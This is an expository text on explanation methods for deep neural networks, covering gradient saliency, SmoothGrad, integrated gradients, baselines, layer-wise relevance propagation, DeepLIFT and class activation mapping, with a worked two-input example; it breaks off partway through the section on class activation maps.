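# Explanation methods for deep neural networks: attribution, visualisation and model-agnostic approaches

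## Predictions, explanations and the terms used to describe them

Explanation methods for deep neural networks are techniques for working out why a trained network gave a particular output, or what a part of the network has learned. They are needed because a network's rules come from training rather than from a programmer, so the network can be accurate for a bad reason. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, give the example of medical diagnosis, where tissue images carry artefacts of image quality or labelling that are unrelated to the disease. A model trained on little data may learn to rely on those artefacts. An explanation might reveal this problem, while measuring the model's accuracy on similar images would not.

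### From an input to a prediction

A network takes its input as a list of numbers. For a photograph these are pixel intensities, for a patient record the columns of a table. Each part of the input is a *feature*, and depending on the method a feature may also be a word or a whole region of an image. The numbers pass through a sequence of layers made up of *units*. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

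ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The rectified linear function (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinearity like this, the extra layers would be redundant, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights at every position in the image. The resulting grid of values is a channel, and "unit" can mean either a single neuron or a whole channel.

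The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called the *logit*. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article in the online journal Distill, describes logits as the evidence for each class. One reason to explain the logit instead of the probability is that the probability of "husky" can go up just because the logits of all the other classes went down.

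Every weight in a network can be inspected, but explanation methods are still needed because the weights can be hard to interpret, even in a small network. *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* illustrates this with the rule "if x then y, else z" for three true-or-false inputs. A person can build the rule by hand from two hidden units: ReLU(x + y − 1), which is active when x and y are both true, and ReLU(−x + z), which is active when x is false and z is true. A network of the same size, trained on examples, learned the rule to within 1% error. Its first hidden unit was ReLU(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74), and it is hard to say why the network works. The chapter's classifier for handwritten digits, a very modest network, has about 407,000 weights and biases.

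Many explanation methods start from the *gradient*. The gradient of an output with respect to the input lists, for each feature, the rate at which the output changes when only that feature changes. Software computes it by applying the chain rule backwards through the layers. A ReLU contributes a factor of 1 if its input was positive and 0 if its input was negative, so inactive units add nothing to the gradient. The graph of a ReLU network is a surface of flat pieces joined along folds, which *VII.1 The Construction of Deep Neural Networks* likens to origami. The gradient is the slope of the piece that the current input sits on, and it carries no information about neighbouring pieces.

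### Three different questions

An *attribution* gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Samek and colleagues use the example of a network that predicts the strength of concrete from its recipe. In the attribution for one sample with a low predicted strength, a low cement content and a below-average age lowered the prediction, while a high quantity of blast furnace slag raised it. For an image, the scores form a heatmap over the pixels, called a *saliency map*.

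*Feature visualisation* is the usual tool for finding out what a unit has learned to respond to. It produces an image that activates the unit strongly, typically by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step. It does not explain why the network gave a particular photograph its label. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), the announcement of the Distill article, reports a progression through the layers of one image classifier, from edges to textures, then patterns, then parts of objects.

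An investigator can study how a network's output changes with its input by altering inputs and recording outputs, without examining its internals. A *model-agnostic method* does only this, so it works for any model. *RISE* (2018) presents one such method for images, which assumes no access to the network's parameters, internal features or gradients. Some model-agnostic methods also fit a *surrogate model*, a simple model that approximates the complex one, at least near one input. Many model-agnostic methods produce a score for each feature, so they overlap with attribution methods, but they are distinguished by the access they require.

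Attributions are *local* explanations, which concern a single prediction. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour in general, and one is a poor substitute for the other. An input that maximises the "ill" score may help check what a diagnostic model has learned, but it does little to explain to a patient why their own score fell just over the threshold.

All these approaches can be *post hoc*, meaning that they explain a model after it has been trained, usually for accuracy alone. The alternative is to build a model that people can understand directly.

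### Compared with what?

Saying that a feature contributed to a prediction implies a comparison with what the model would have predicted without that feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with the outcome in the cause's absence. For a neural network, this absence is represented by a *baseline*, a reference input for which the network's score is ideally close to zero. For images, the common choice is a black image.

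Choosing a baseline can be difficult. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a health model with blood sugar among its features. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, so zero is a poor way to represent "no information". If a patient had that reading, a method that multiplies by the difference from a baseline of zero would attribute none of the alarming prediction to blood sugar, because the difference is zero. Similarly, a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution even when they make up the object.

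Once there is a baseline, it makes sense to ask whether the scores account for the whole change. Write f for the network's output, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and aᵢ for the score of feature i. An attribution has *completeness* if

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is most obviously useful when the output is itself a quantity someone cares about, such as an insurance premium. The customer may want the contributions to add up to the difference between the premium and the reference figure. But the property only constrains the total, so the contributions can add up exactly and still be assigned to the wrong features.

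### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that the literature had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, and *faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but not faithful, for instance when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending together with a persuasive but false account of how the model made it.

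An experiment on image classifiers shows how easily this can happen. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a standard type of network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with some weights permanently set to zero so that the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows could not influence the prediction. The network remained a decent classifier, with the right label among its top five guesses 87.0% of the time, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the zeroed weights. They then gave it pictures containing two animals of the same kind, one in the upper part and one in the bottom strip that could not affect the prediction.

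Grad-CAM, a widely used heatmap method, highlighted parts of the strip anyway. Across 100 composite photographs, the strip's share of the heatmap averaged 22.7%, measured as the Euclidean norm of that part of the map relative to the whole, when it should have been zero. A person looking at such a map would see colour on both animals and find nothing wrong, since both are good evidence for the label, but the map misrepresents what this network used.

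A heatmap can also be uninformative even when it highlights plausible parts of an image. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps that look essentially the same, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Anyone shown only the husky map would probably have thought it explained why the model classified the image as a husky.

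People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlights would have no connection with how the model worked.

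They also think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is much smaller than the model, so it loses information, and a determined critic can always find a case where it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. That question still has no settled answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls faithfulness "an open validation problem" because researchers measure it through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions vary across tasks and models. Researchers can read every number inside the network, but they have no agreed way to reduce those numbers to reasons that an explanation could match or fail to match.

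### A function small enough to check by hand

For a very small network, at least, every relevant fact is on the table. Consider

f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂)

One can think of x₁ and x₂ as two cues for some class, where the first counts double and the score has a ceiling of 1. Written as a network, the function needs a single hidden unit:

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x₁ − x₂)

The hidden unit has weights −2 and −1 and a bias of 1. The output layer multiplies the hidden unit's value by −1 and adds 1. The input to explain is (1, 1), with both cues present, and the baseline is (0, 0), with both absent.

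| Input (x₁, x₂) | 1 − 2·x₁ − x₂ | After ReLU | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), the baseline | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | −1.7 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1), the input | −2 | 0 | 1 |

The output f rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Near the baseline the gradient is (2, 1), which matches the weights in the formula. At (1, 1) the hidden unit is off and the gradient is (0, 0), so small changes to either cue have no effect on the output. Deleting one cue has no effect either, because the other is enough to keep f at 1, so the output drops only if both cues shrink.

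The example adapts two from the literature. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, used a two-input network of this kind, with equal weights, to show that an output can depend on its inputs even when the gradient is zero and removing a single input doesn't change the output. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same point about gradients with a function of one variable, 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Large networks behave like this too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* plots an image classifier's output as a picture fades in from black, and the score for the correct class rises early and then levels off. This is usually called *saturation*.

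Knowing the function completely does not determine how to divide the credit of 1 between x₁ and x₂, and the unequal weights make the choice harder. Completeness requires the two scores to add up to 1, but (1, 0), (½, ½) and (5, −4) all do. Giving x₁ more can be justified because its weight is double that of x₂, and half of it would already have reached the ceiling. Equal shares can also be justified, because either cue was sufficient and neither was necessary. Someone who wants to know what would happen if one cue went missing could reasonably drop completeness and give both a score of zero.

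### What could count as evidence

If people can disagree about how to explain even this function, an explanation of a large network needs independent support. Some of that support is mathematical. A proof can show that a method always has a property such as completeness, or that no method can have certain properties together, and it holds for every network that meets its assumptions. It does not show whether the property matters to anyone using the method.

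Researchers experimenting on real models often remove the features with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls. This approach is useful because it doesn't require knowing the right answer. However, a photograph with grey patches is an *off-distribution input*, unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues warned that the output may fall for that reason alone. They reported that they could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish the side effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method.

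Building a network so that the right explanation is known in advance, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues did with their blocked strip, avoids much of this problem. A method that highlights the strip is wrong, and no one has to guess why the score changed. But the network is artificial, so a method that passes this test may still fail on an ordinary network.

Experiments with people measure whether explanations help someone predict a model's behaviour, catch its errors or make better decisions. As the punctuation example suggests, success in these experiments is evidence that an explanation is useful, but only weak evidence that it is faithful. Reports from hospitals, security teams and companies come closest to the purpose of explanation methods. They can show that an explanation led somebody to a real fault, but without a comparison group they can't show whether a simpler check would also have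 found it.

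## Attribution from gradients

Training a network already requires gradients, so the same software can compute the gradient of an output with respect to the input with little extra work. This makes the gradient an obvious starting point for attribution. Gradient-based methods differ mainly in where they evaluate the gradient and how they use it.

### The raw gradient

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The size of a pixel's weight shows how much that pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but near a particular image x₀ a linear function approximates it:

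f(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂f/∂x at x₀

The weights w are the gradient of the class score at that image. To draw a saliency map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of the gradient in each colour channel and kept the largest value for each pixel. The calculation takes one backward pass through the network. Bright pixels on the map mark where a small change to the image would alter the score a lot, and the researchers expected these pixels to lie on the object.

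Gradient maps carry some information about where objects are, though not necessarily about what the network used to classify the image. Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to outline objects in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they had trained the network only on image labels, not object positions.

The same gradient can produce rather different maps depending on how it is displayed. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs. A ball produces negative gradients if it is dark on a bright background and positive ones if it is white on a dark background, so the sign indicates little about the class. The sign is informative for handwritten digits that are always white. Smilkov and colleagues also recommend capping values at the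 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black.

### Saturation

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, examined a photograph that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of or above the camera. When they blacked out those areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. Most of the high-gradient pixels in the altered photograph were still outside the camera.

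They attributed this to saturation and measured how common it was. They multiplied the pixel values of thirty random photographs by a factor α that ran from 0 (black) to 1 (the original). The score of the top class levelled off for every image, and for most by about α = 0.2. The logits levelled off too, so the softmax function was not the only cause. They hypothesised that important features have large gradients early in training and that these gradients shrink once the network has learned the features well. If so, the gradient is a particularly poor guide to the features behind a confident prediction.

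The running example, f(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2·x₁ + x₂), saturates in the same way. Its gradient at (1, 1) is (0, 0), even though removing both cues would lower the output from 1 to 0.

### Multiplying by the input

A simple modification multiplies each feature's gradient by its value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, found that multiplying the gradient by the input improved saliency maps substantially. They describe the product as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were set to zero.

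Multiplying the gradient by the input also changes what the scores mean. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The gradient is (1.05, 10), which is what an investor needs to know when deciding where to put the next dollar. If the investor has put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the predicted capital comes from the first investment.

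For a linear model the products are exact. For a network they are reliable only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the input falls to zero, which saturation rules out. In the running example the products are 1·0 and 1·0, so gradient times input also gives (0, 0). Shrikumar and colleagues saw a similar failure in a network they trained to recognise DNA sequences containing both of the patterns GATA and CAGATG, where gradient times input missed GATA.

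The sharper maps are also partly misleading. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product of gradient and input even if the gradient has none. Black pixels get no attribution if their value is zero, just as with a black baseline.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Another approach keeps the backward pass but changes what happens at each ReLU. It began as a way of studying units in the middle of a network. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) used a method called *deconvolution* to show which pattern in an image had activated a given unit. The method runs the image through the network, sets every other activation in the unit's layer to zero and sends the remaining one back towards the pixels.

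Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each small region, so the method records where each maximum came from and returns the signal to that position on the way back. At convolutional layers it applies the original filters, flipped. At each ReLU it sets negative signals to zero, because the activations it is meant to reconstruct are never negative. Simonyan and colleagues showed that every step except the ReLU one matches the ordinary gradient calculation.

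Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, had built a network without pooling layers, so there were no recorded positions to use. Deconvolution then failed to produce recognisable images for the higher layers. Their solution, *guided backpropagation*, applies the ordinary gradient's rule and the deconvolution rule together. Write z for the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and R for the signal arriving on the way back:

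| Method | R passes the ReLU only if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | R > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and R > 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner pictures, but they no longer show the gradient. Blocking negative signals discards evidence against a class, and it can also discard evidence in favour. In the running example at (0.2, 0.2), below the ceiling, the gradient is (2, 1). The hidden unit feeds the output through a weight of −1, so the signal reaching its ReLU is negative. Deconvolution and guided backpropagation both block this signal and give both cues a score of zero, although increasing either cue would raise the output by reducing the hidden unit's activation.

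In tests on photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps for some images but failed on others, especially those with uniform backgrounds. Of the methods they compared, it was the worst at separating the evidence for two classes of object in the same picture. *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that both methods merely recover the input image. Guided backpropagation also does badly in tests that randomise the network's weights.

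### Why gradient maps look noisy

The raw gradient of a photograph usually looks like scattered dots, only roughly concentrated on the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates with changes to the image that are too small to matter, though the scattered pixels may be central to the network's decision. They gradually changed a photograph into a slightly noisy copy that a person could not tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply. They treated this as support for their conjecture, not as proof.

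Network depth probably contributes to the instability of saliency maps. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017) compares gradients at nearby inputs. In a 50-layer feedforward network, the gradients were indistinguishable from white noise, while in a network of the same depth with shortcut connections between layers, they stayed partly correlated. The paper is about why deep networks are hard to train, but the same instability would affect a saliency map.

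There is also a purely mathematical reason why a network's gradient can be rough even when its output is nearly smooth. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation relative to slow variation. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a score changes the score by at most 0.001 in either direction, but changes its slope by as much as 1 in either direction.

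The noise in a gradient map may reflect the function that the network computes rather than an error. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-based Explanations* (2025) links the noise to the sharpness of that function, and treats a simpler map as possibly less faithful. Changing how the network is trained can also remove much of the noise, even with the same explanation method. Networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs have sparse gradient maps, and *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) proves why this happens in two-layer ReLU networks.

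The intuition comes from a linear model, where an attacker who can shift every pixel by up to ε can move the score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Training against such attacks penalises that sum, and such ℓ1 penalties tend to push many weights to zero. So at least some of the noise in an ordinary network's map seems to come from the network itself. How much is unclear, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes it as uncertain whether the noise encodes real features or reflects the limits of the method.

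### SmoothGrad

If the gradient at one point is unstable, an average over nearby points may be more informative. SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, adds random noise to the image n times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

aᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x + εₖ

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got the best balance between sharpness and structure with σ at 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Across 200 random images, they judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from the raw gradient or integrated gradients. They judged by eye because they had no correct maps to compare with, so the result is stronger evidence that the maps are plausible than that they are faithful.

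Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the average is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output after blurring with Gaussian noise. This holds only if the gradients keep their signs. Many implementations average absolute values, which does not give the gradient of any smoothed model.

SmoothGrad was designed to reduce noise in gradient maps, and it does little about saturation. At (1, 1) in the running example, adding noise with σ = 0.2 switches the hidden unit back on in only about four in a million copies of the input, so the average gradient is practically zero.

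The noise that SmoothGrad adds can push pixels outside the range of valid values. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range values, with a proportion as high as 12.62% in one experiment, and proposes adaptive sampling to reduce it.

### Integrated gradients

The remedy for saturation is to look at the gradient where the output is still changing. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2016 and developed in their 2017 paper, follows a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and accumulates gradients along the way:

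aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

The integral is the feature's average gradient along the line, and the factor in front is how much the feature changes along it. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the products of these two terms, summed over all features, equal the total change in f along the line, so completeness holds.

In the running example the line goes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both cues equal α and the output is min(1, 3α). It reaches the ceiling at α = 1/3. The gradient is (2, 1) before that point and (0, 0) after it:

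a₁ = (1 − 0) · (2 · 1/3 + 0 · 2/3) = 2/3

a₂ = (1 − 0) · (1 · 1/3 + 0 · 2/3) = 1/3

The scores add up to 1, the full rise in the output. The first cue's score is twice the second's because its weight is twice as large over the only part of the path where the output changes.

For a real network, software replaces the integral with an average over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, but a translation model needed 100 to 1,000 because it was so nonlinear. They advise checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and using more points if they don't. In the running example, 20 points starting one step after the baseline give (0.6, 0.3), a total that is 10% too low, and 100 points give (0.66, 0.33). With a single point, at the input itself, the method reduces to gradient times input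 and again gives (0, 0).

### The choice of baseline

The choice of baseline affects whether black pixels get credit, the total of the scores, and how that total is divided. Suppose x₂ is normally 0.5 in the running example, so we use (0, 0.5) as the baseline. The output then starts at 0.5 and reaches the ceiling at α = 0.2. The scores become 1 · 2 · 0.2 = 0.4 and 0.5 · 1 · 0.2 = 0.1, so the first cue's share rises from two-thirds to four-fifths.

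Sundararajan and colleagues want the baseline to convey a complete absence of signal as well as have a near-zero score. The score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" was zero. Attributions measured from that picture could reflect the microscope as well as the input. Random noise would be a reasonable alternative to a black image, though Sundararajan and colleagues say black may show edges more cleanly.

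For text, "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" represents the absence of a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that stands for the word in the network, with zeros. Although no real word has that embedding, the paper justifies the choice by noting that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Attributions computed with this baseline showed that a question classifier relied sensibly on "how many" to predict a numerical answer, but also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question.

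One way to avoid choosing a single baseline is *expected gradients*, which averages the integrated gradients from many baselines drawn at random, usually from the training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) gives an efficient version that evaluates the gradient at one random point on the line from each baseline to the input. If (0, 0) and (0, 0.5) are equally likely baselines in the running example, the scores average about (0.53, 0.22). They add up to 0.75, which is the output minus the average output at the two baselines. A black pixel can now get credit, since most baselines are not black there. But someone still has to decide which examples to draw from, and the scores now describe how the input differs from that population.

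*Boundary-based integrated gradients* instead uses as its baseline the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Wang and colleagues' reason is that the gradient at an input far from the decision boundary may carry little information about the decision. This baseline is close to the kind Sundararajan and colleagues warned against. It makes sense for explaining why the model chose one class over another, but not for explaining what the object contributed compared with its absence.

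### Other paths

A straight line is only one path from the baseline to the input. In the running example, raising x₁ first and then x₂ gives attributions of (1, 0), because x₁ alone brings the output to its ceiling, and raising x₂ first gives (0, 1). Both satisfy completeness, as do the attributions from the straight line.

*Blur integrated gradients* starts from a heavily blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. In the limit of extreme blur, the starting point is a uniform image of the average colour, so the user doesn't have to choose a baseline. A black object in a bright scene starts lighter than it ends, so it can receive attribution. The path may also avoid some artefacts of fading in from black, where intermediate images can contain features that the original lacks.

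Other variants address noise that accumulates along the path after the output has levelled off, where individual pixels can have large gradients even though the output barely changes. *Split integrated gradients* stops integrating once the output has covered a chosen fraction of its rise. With a fraction of 0.9, the attributions in the running example are (0.6, 0.3), which do not satisfy completeness.

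*Guided integrated gradients* keeps completeness but uses a path that depends on the model. At each step, according to Wang and colleagues, it finds the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients, perhaps a tenth of them, and moves those to their final values. The aim is to avoid regions where the gradient is large and erratic. Applied literally to the running example, this rule moves x₂ first because its gradient is 1, while that of x₁ is 2. The output then reaches the ceiling before x₁ has moved, so the attribution is (0, 1). A two-feature example is an unfair test of a method meant for thousands of pixels, but it shows that a path chosen to reduce noise can also reverse the ranking of features. Sarpong and Commey note a related drawback, which is that two features with identical roles in the function may receive different scores.

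*Important direction gradient integration* (IDGI) changes how each step's credit is divided among the inputs. A step along the path usually has a component perpendicular to the gradient, which adds noise to the scores without changing the output. IDGI takes the actual change in output over the step and divides it in proportion to the squared gradients. In the running example, the squared gradients are in the ratio 4 to 1, so the scores are (0.8, 0.2), even though this function has no noise to remove.

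Wang and colleagues report that visible noise persists despite all these variants. Like several of the methods' inventors, they attribute the noise mainly to the design of the methods. The results on adversarial training suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, because the maps became sparse when the network changed and the method stayed the same.

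## Attribution layer by layer: relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and class activation maps

A gradient describes a network as one function, whereas *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) and DeepLIFT use the fact that the network is a chain of layers, each much simpler than the whole. They start from the output and divide the credit for it one layer at a time until they reach the input. Class activation mapping stops at a late layer and draws its map there.

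### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gave every unit a *relevance*, its share of the credit for the prediction. The relevance of the output unit is the score itself. Each unit then passes its relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. Write zᵢⱼ for the contribution of unit i to unit j, which is i's value times the weight between them, and zⱼ for the sum of all contributions to j, including its bias. The basic rule is

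Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

Without biases, the total relevance is the same in every layer, so the scores of the input features add up to f(x). Samek and colleagues compare this conservation with an electrical circuit, where the current into a junction equals the current out of it. Unlike completeness, conservation involves no baseline, so the scores account for the whole output.

Bach and colleagues use a counterexample to show that conservation alone does not make an explanation sensible. If a rule divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution, the shares add up to the score, but every feature gets the same sign as the prediction. A feature that counted against the class therefore appears to support it.

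A small layer shows how the basic rule works and where it fails. Three units with values 3, 1 and 2 feed unit j through weights 2, 2 and −3, with no bias. Their contributions are 6, 2 and −6, which add up to 2. If j has a relevance of 2, it passes back 6, 2 and −6. The same three units feed unit k through weights 1, 1 and 0. If k has a relevance of 4, it passes back 3, 1 and 0. Each lower unit adds up what it receives, giving 9, 3 and −6. The total is 6, the same as in the layer above.

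If the weight of −3 is changed to −3.95, the contributions to j almost cancel and zⱼ falls to 0.1. If j's relevance is still 2, the first unit receives 120 from it and the third receives −158. The total is still 2, but the individual scores are much larger than before.

The *epsilon rule* prevents this by adding a constant ε to the denominator (or subtracting it, if zⱼ is negative):

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) · Rⱼ

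With ε = 2, the first unit receives about 5.7 instead of 120. The rule suppresses relevance that passes through units whose inputs nearly cancel. However, ε absorbs part of the relevance, and a very large ε absorbs nearly all of it.

The *alpha-beta rule* treats positive and negative contributions separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α · zᵢⱼ⁺ / zⱼ⁺ + β · zᵢⱼ⁻ / zⱼ⁻) · Rⱼ, where α + β = 1

Here zⱼ⁺ is the sum of the positive contributions to j and zⱼ⁻ the sum of the negative ones. Neither denominator can come close to zero through cancellation. Later papers usually reverse the sign of β and write the condition as α − β = 1. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 suppresses negative contributions altogether, so the map contains no evidence against the class. For unit j with its original weights, the rules give these shares:

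| Rule | First unit | Second unit | Third unit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 6 | 2 | −6 | 2 |
| Epsilon, ε = 2 | 3 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* describes applying the epsilon rule to the final fully connected layer of a tissue classifier and the alpha-beta rule to its convolutional layers. For the lower convolutional layers, Samek and colleagues recommend the *gamma rule*, which multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before dividing the relevance. This favours positive contributions without discarding the negative ones. Mixing rules is useful, but a description of an LRP map is then complete only if it lists the rule for every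 layer.

LRP needs only one backward pass, so it is fast. On VGG-16, a standard convolutional image classifier, Samek and colleagues produced 204 LRP explanations per second, compared with 5.8 for a smoothed version of integrated gradients and 2.4 for covering up patches of the image one at a time. But LRP software has to handle each type of layer explicitly, whereas integrated gradients needs only the ordinary gradient.

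### When the bias takes the credit

In the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − 2·x₁ − x₂), the output at (1, 1) is 1. The hidden unit's value is 0, so all the relevance goes to the output unit's bias of 1. The epsilon rule, for any ε, and the alpha-beta rule therefore both give the inputs attributions of (0, 0).

Saturation is again the cause. At (0.2, 0.2), below the ceiling, the basic rule gives (0.4, 0.2), which sum to the output of 0.6. The biases of the output and hidden units receive 1 and −1, which cancel.

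Bach and colleagues mention that one can redistribute a bias's relevance among the units in the layer below. If we divide it equally at each step, the basic rule gives (¾, ¼) at (1, 1). This restores the total, but relevance now flows through a hidden unit that was switched off. The equal division is also a convention unrelated to the cues' effects.

### DeepLIFT

Shrikumar and colleagues designed DeepLIFT to pass back changes instead of values. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input, their term for a baseline, and records how much each unit changes between the two. For a ReLU, the *Rescale rule* uses the multiplier

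m = Δh / Δz

where Δz is the change in the number entering the ReLU and Δh the change in the number leaving it. For a weighted sum the multiplier is just the weight. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, so a single backward pass gives a multiplier for every feature. The feature's score is its multiplier times its change from the reference.

Take (0, 0) as the reference in the running example. The number entering the hidden unit's ReLU goes from 1 to −2, so Δz = −3. The number leaving it goes from 1 to 0, so Δh = −1 and the multiplier is 1/3. The gradient at this point would be zero. Combining the multiplier with the weights on either side gives

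a₁ = 1 · (−2) · 1/3 · (−1) = 2/3

a₂ = 1 · (−1) · 1/3 · (−1) = 1/3

The scores add up to 1, and in general DeepLIFT satisfies completeness. Biases get no credit because they are the same in both runs and cancel in the differences. The result matches integrated gradients here because, with a single ReLU, Δh/Δz is exactly the average gradient along the straight line from reference to input. In larger networks the two methods can give different scores.

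Measuring differences also removes sudden jumps in the scores. Shrikumar and colleagues use the example of a ReLU with a bias of −10, whose output starts to rise when its input x passes 10. Just below that threshold, gradient times input gives x a score of zero. At x = 10.1, it gives x a score of 10.1 and the bias a score of −10, although the output is only 0.1. With a reference of zero, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.1.

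The Rescale rule can still give a score of zero to a feature that matters. A ReLU network can compute the smaller of two numbers as i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂). For the inputs 3 and 2 and a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives scores of (0, 2), which credits only the smaller number, although the output depends on both. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore proposed a second rule, *RevealCancel*, which handles the positive and negative changes entering a ReLU separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive part first and the effect of adding it second. For this example it gives (1, 1). In the running example both cues push the hidden unit in the same direction, so the two rules agree.

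Choosing a reference is a problem for DeepLIFT, as it is for integrated gradients. For DNA sequences, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results by using the background frequencies of the four bases as the reference, and by averaging over shuffled copies of the sequence.

### Class activation mapping

LRP and DeepLIFT trace credit back to individual pixels. Class activation mapping (CAM) instead uses the last convolutional layer of an image classifier, which still keeps a rough layout of the image. Each channel in that layer is a small grid that shows where in the image a learned pattern appears.

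Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used networks that average each of these channels over all positions and then compute the class score as a weighted sum of the averages. Write Aₖ(p) for the value of channel k at position p, and wₖ for the weight that connects channel k to the class. Averaging and weighting can happen in either order, so the class score is also the average over positions of

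M(p) = Σₖ wₖ · Aₖ(p)

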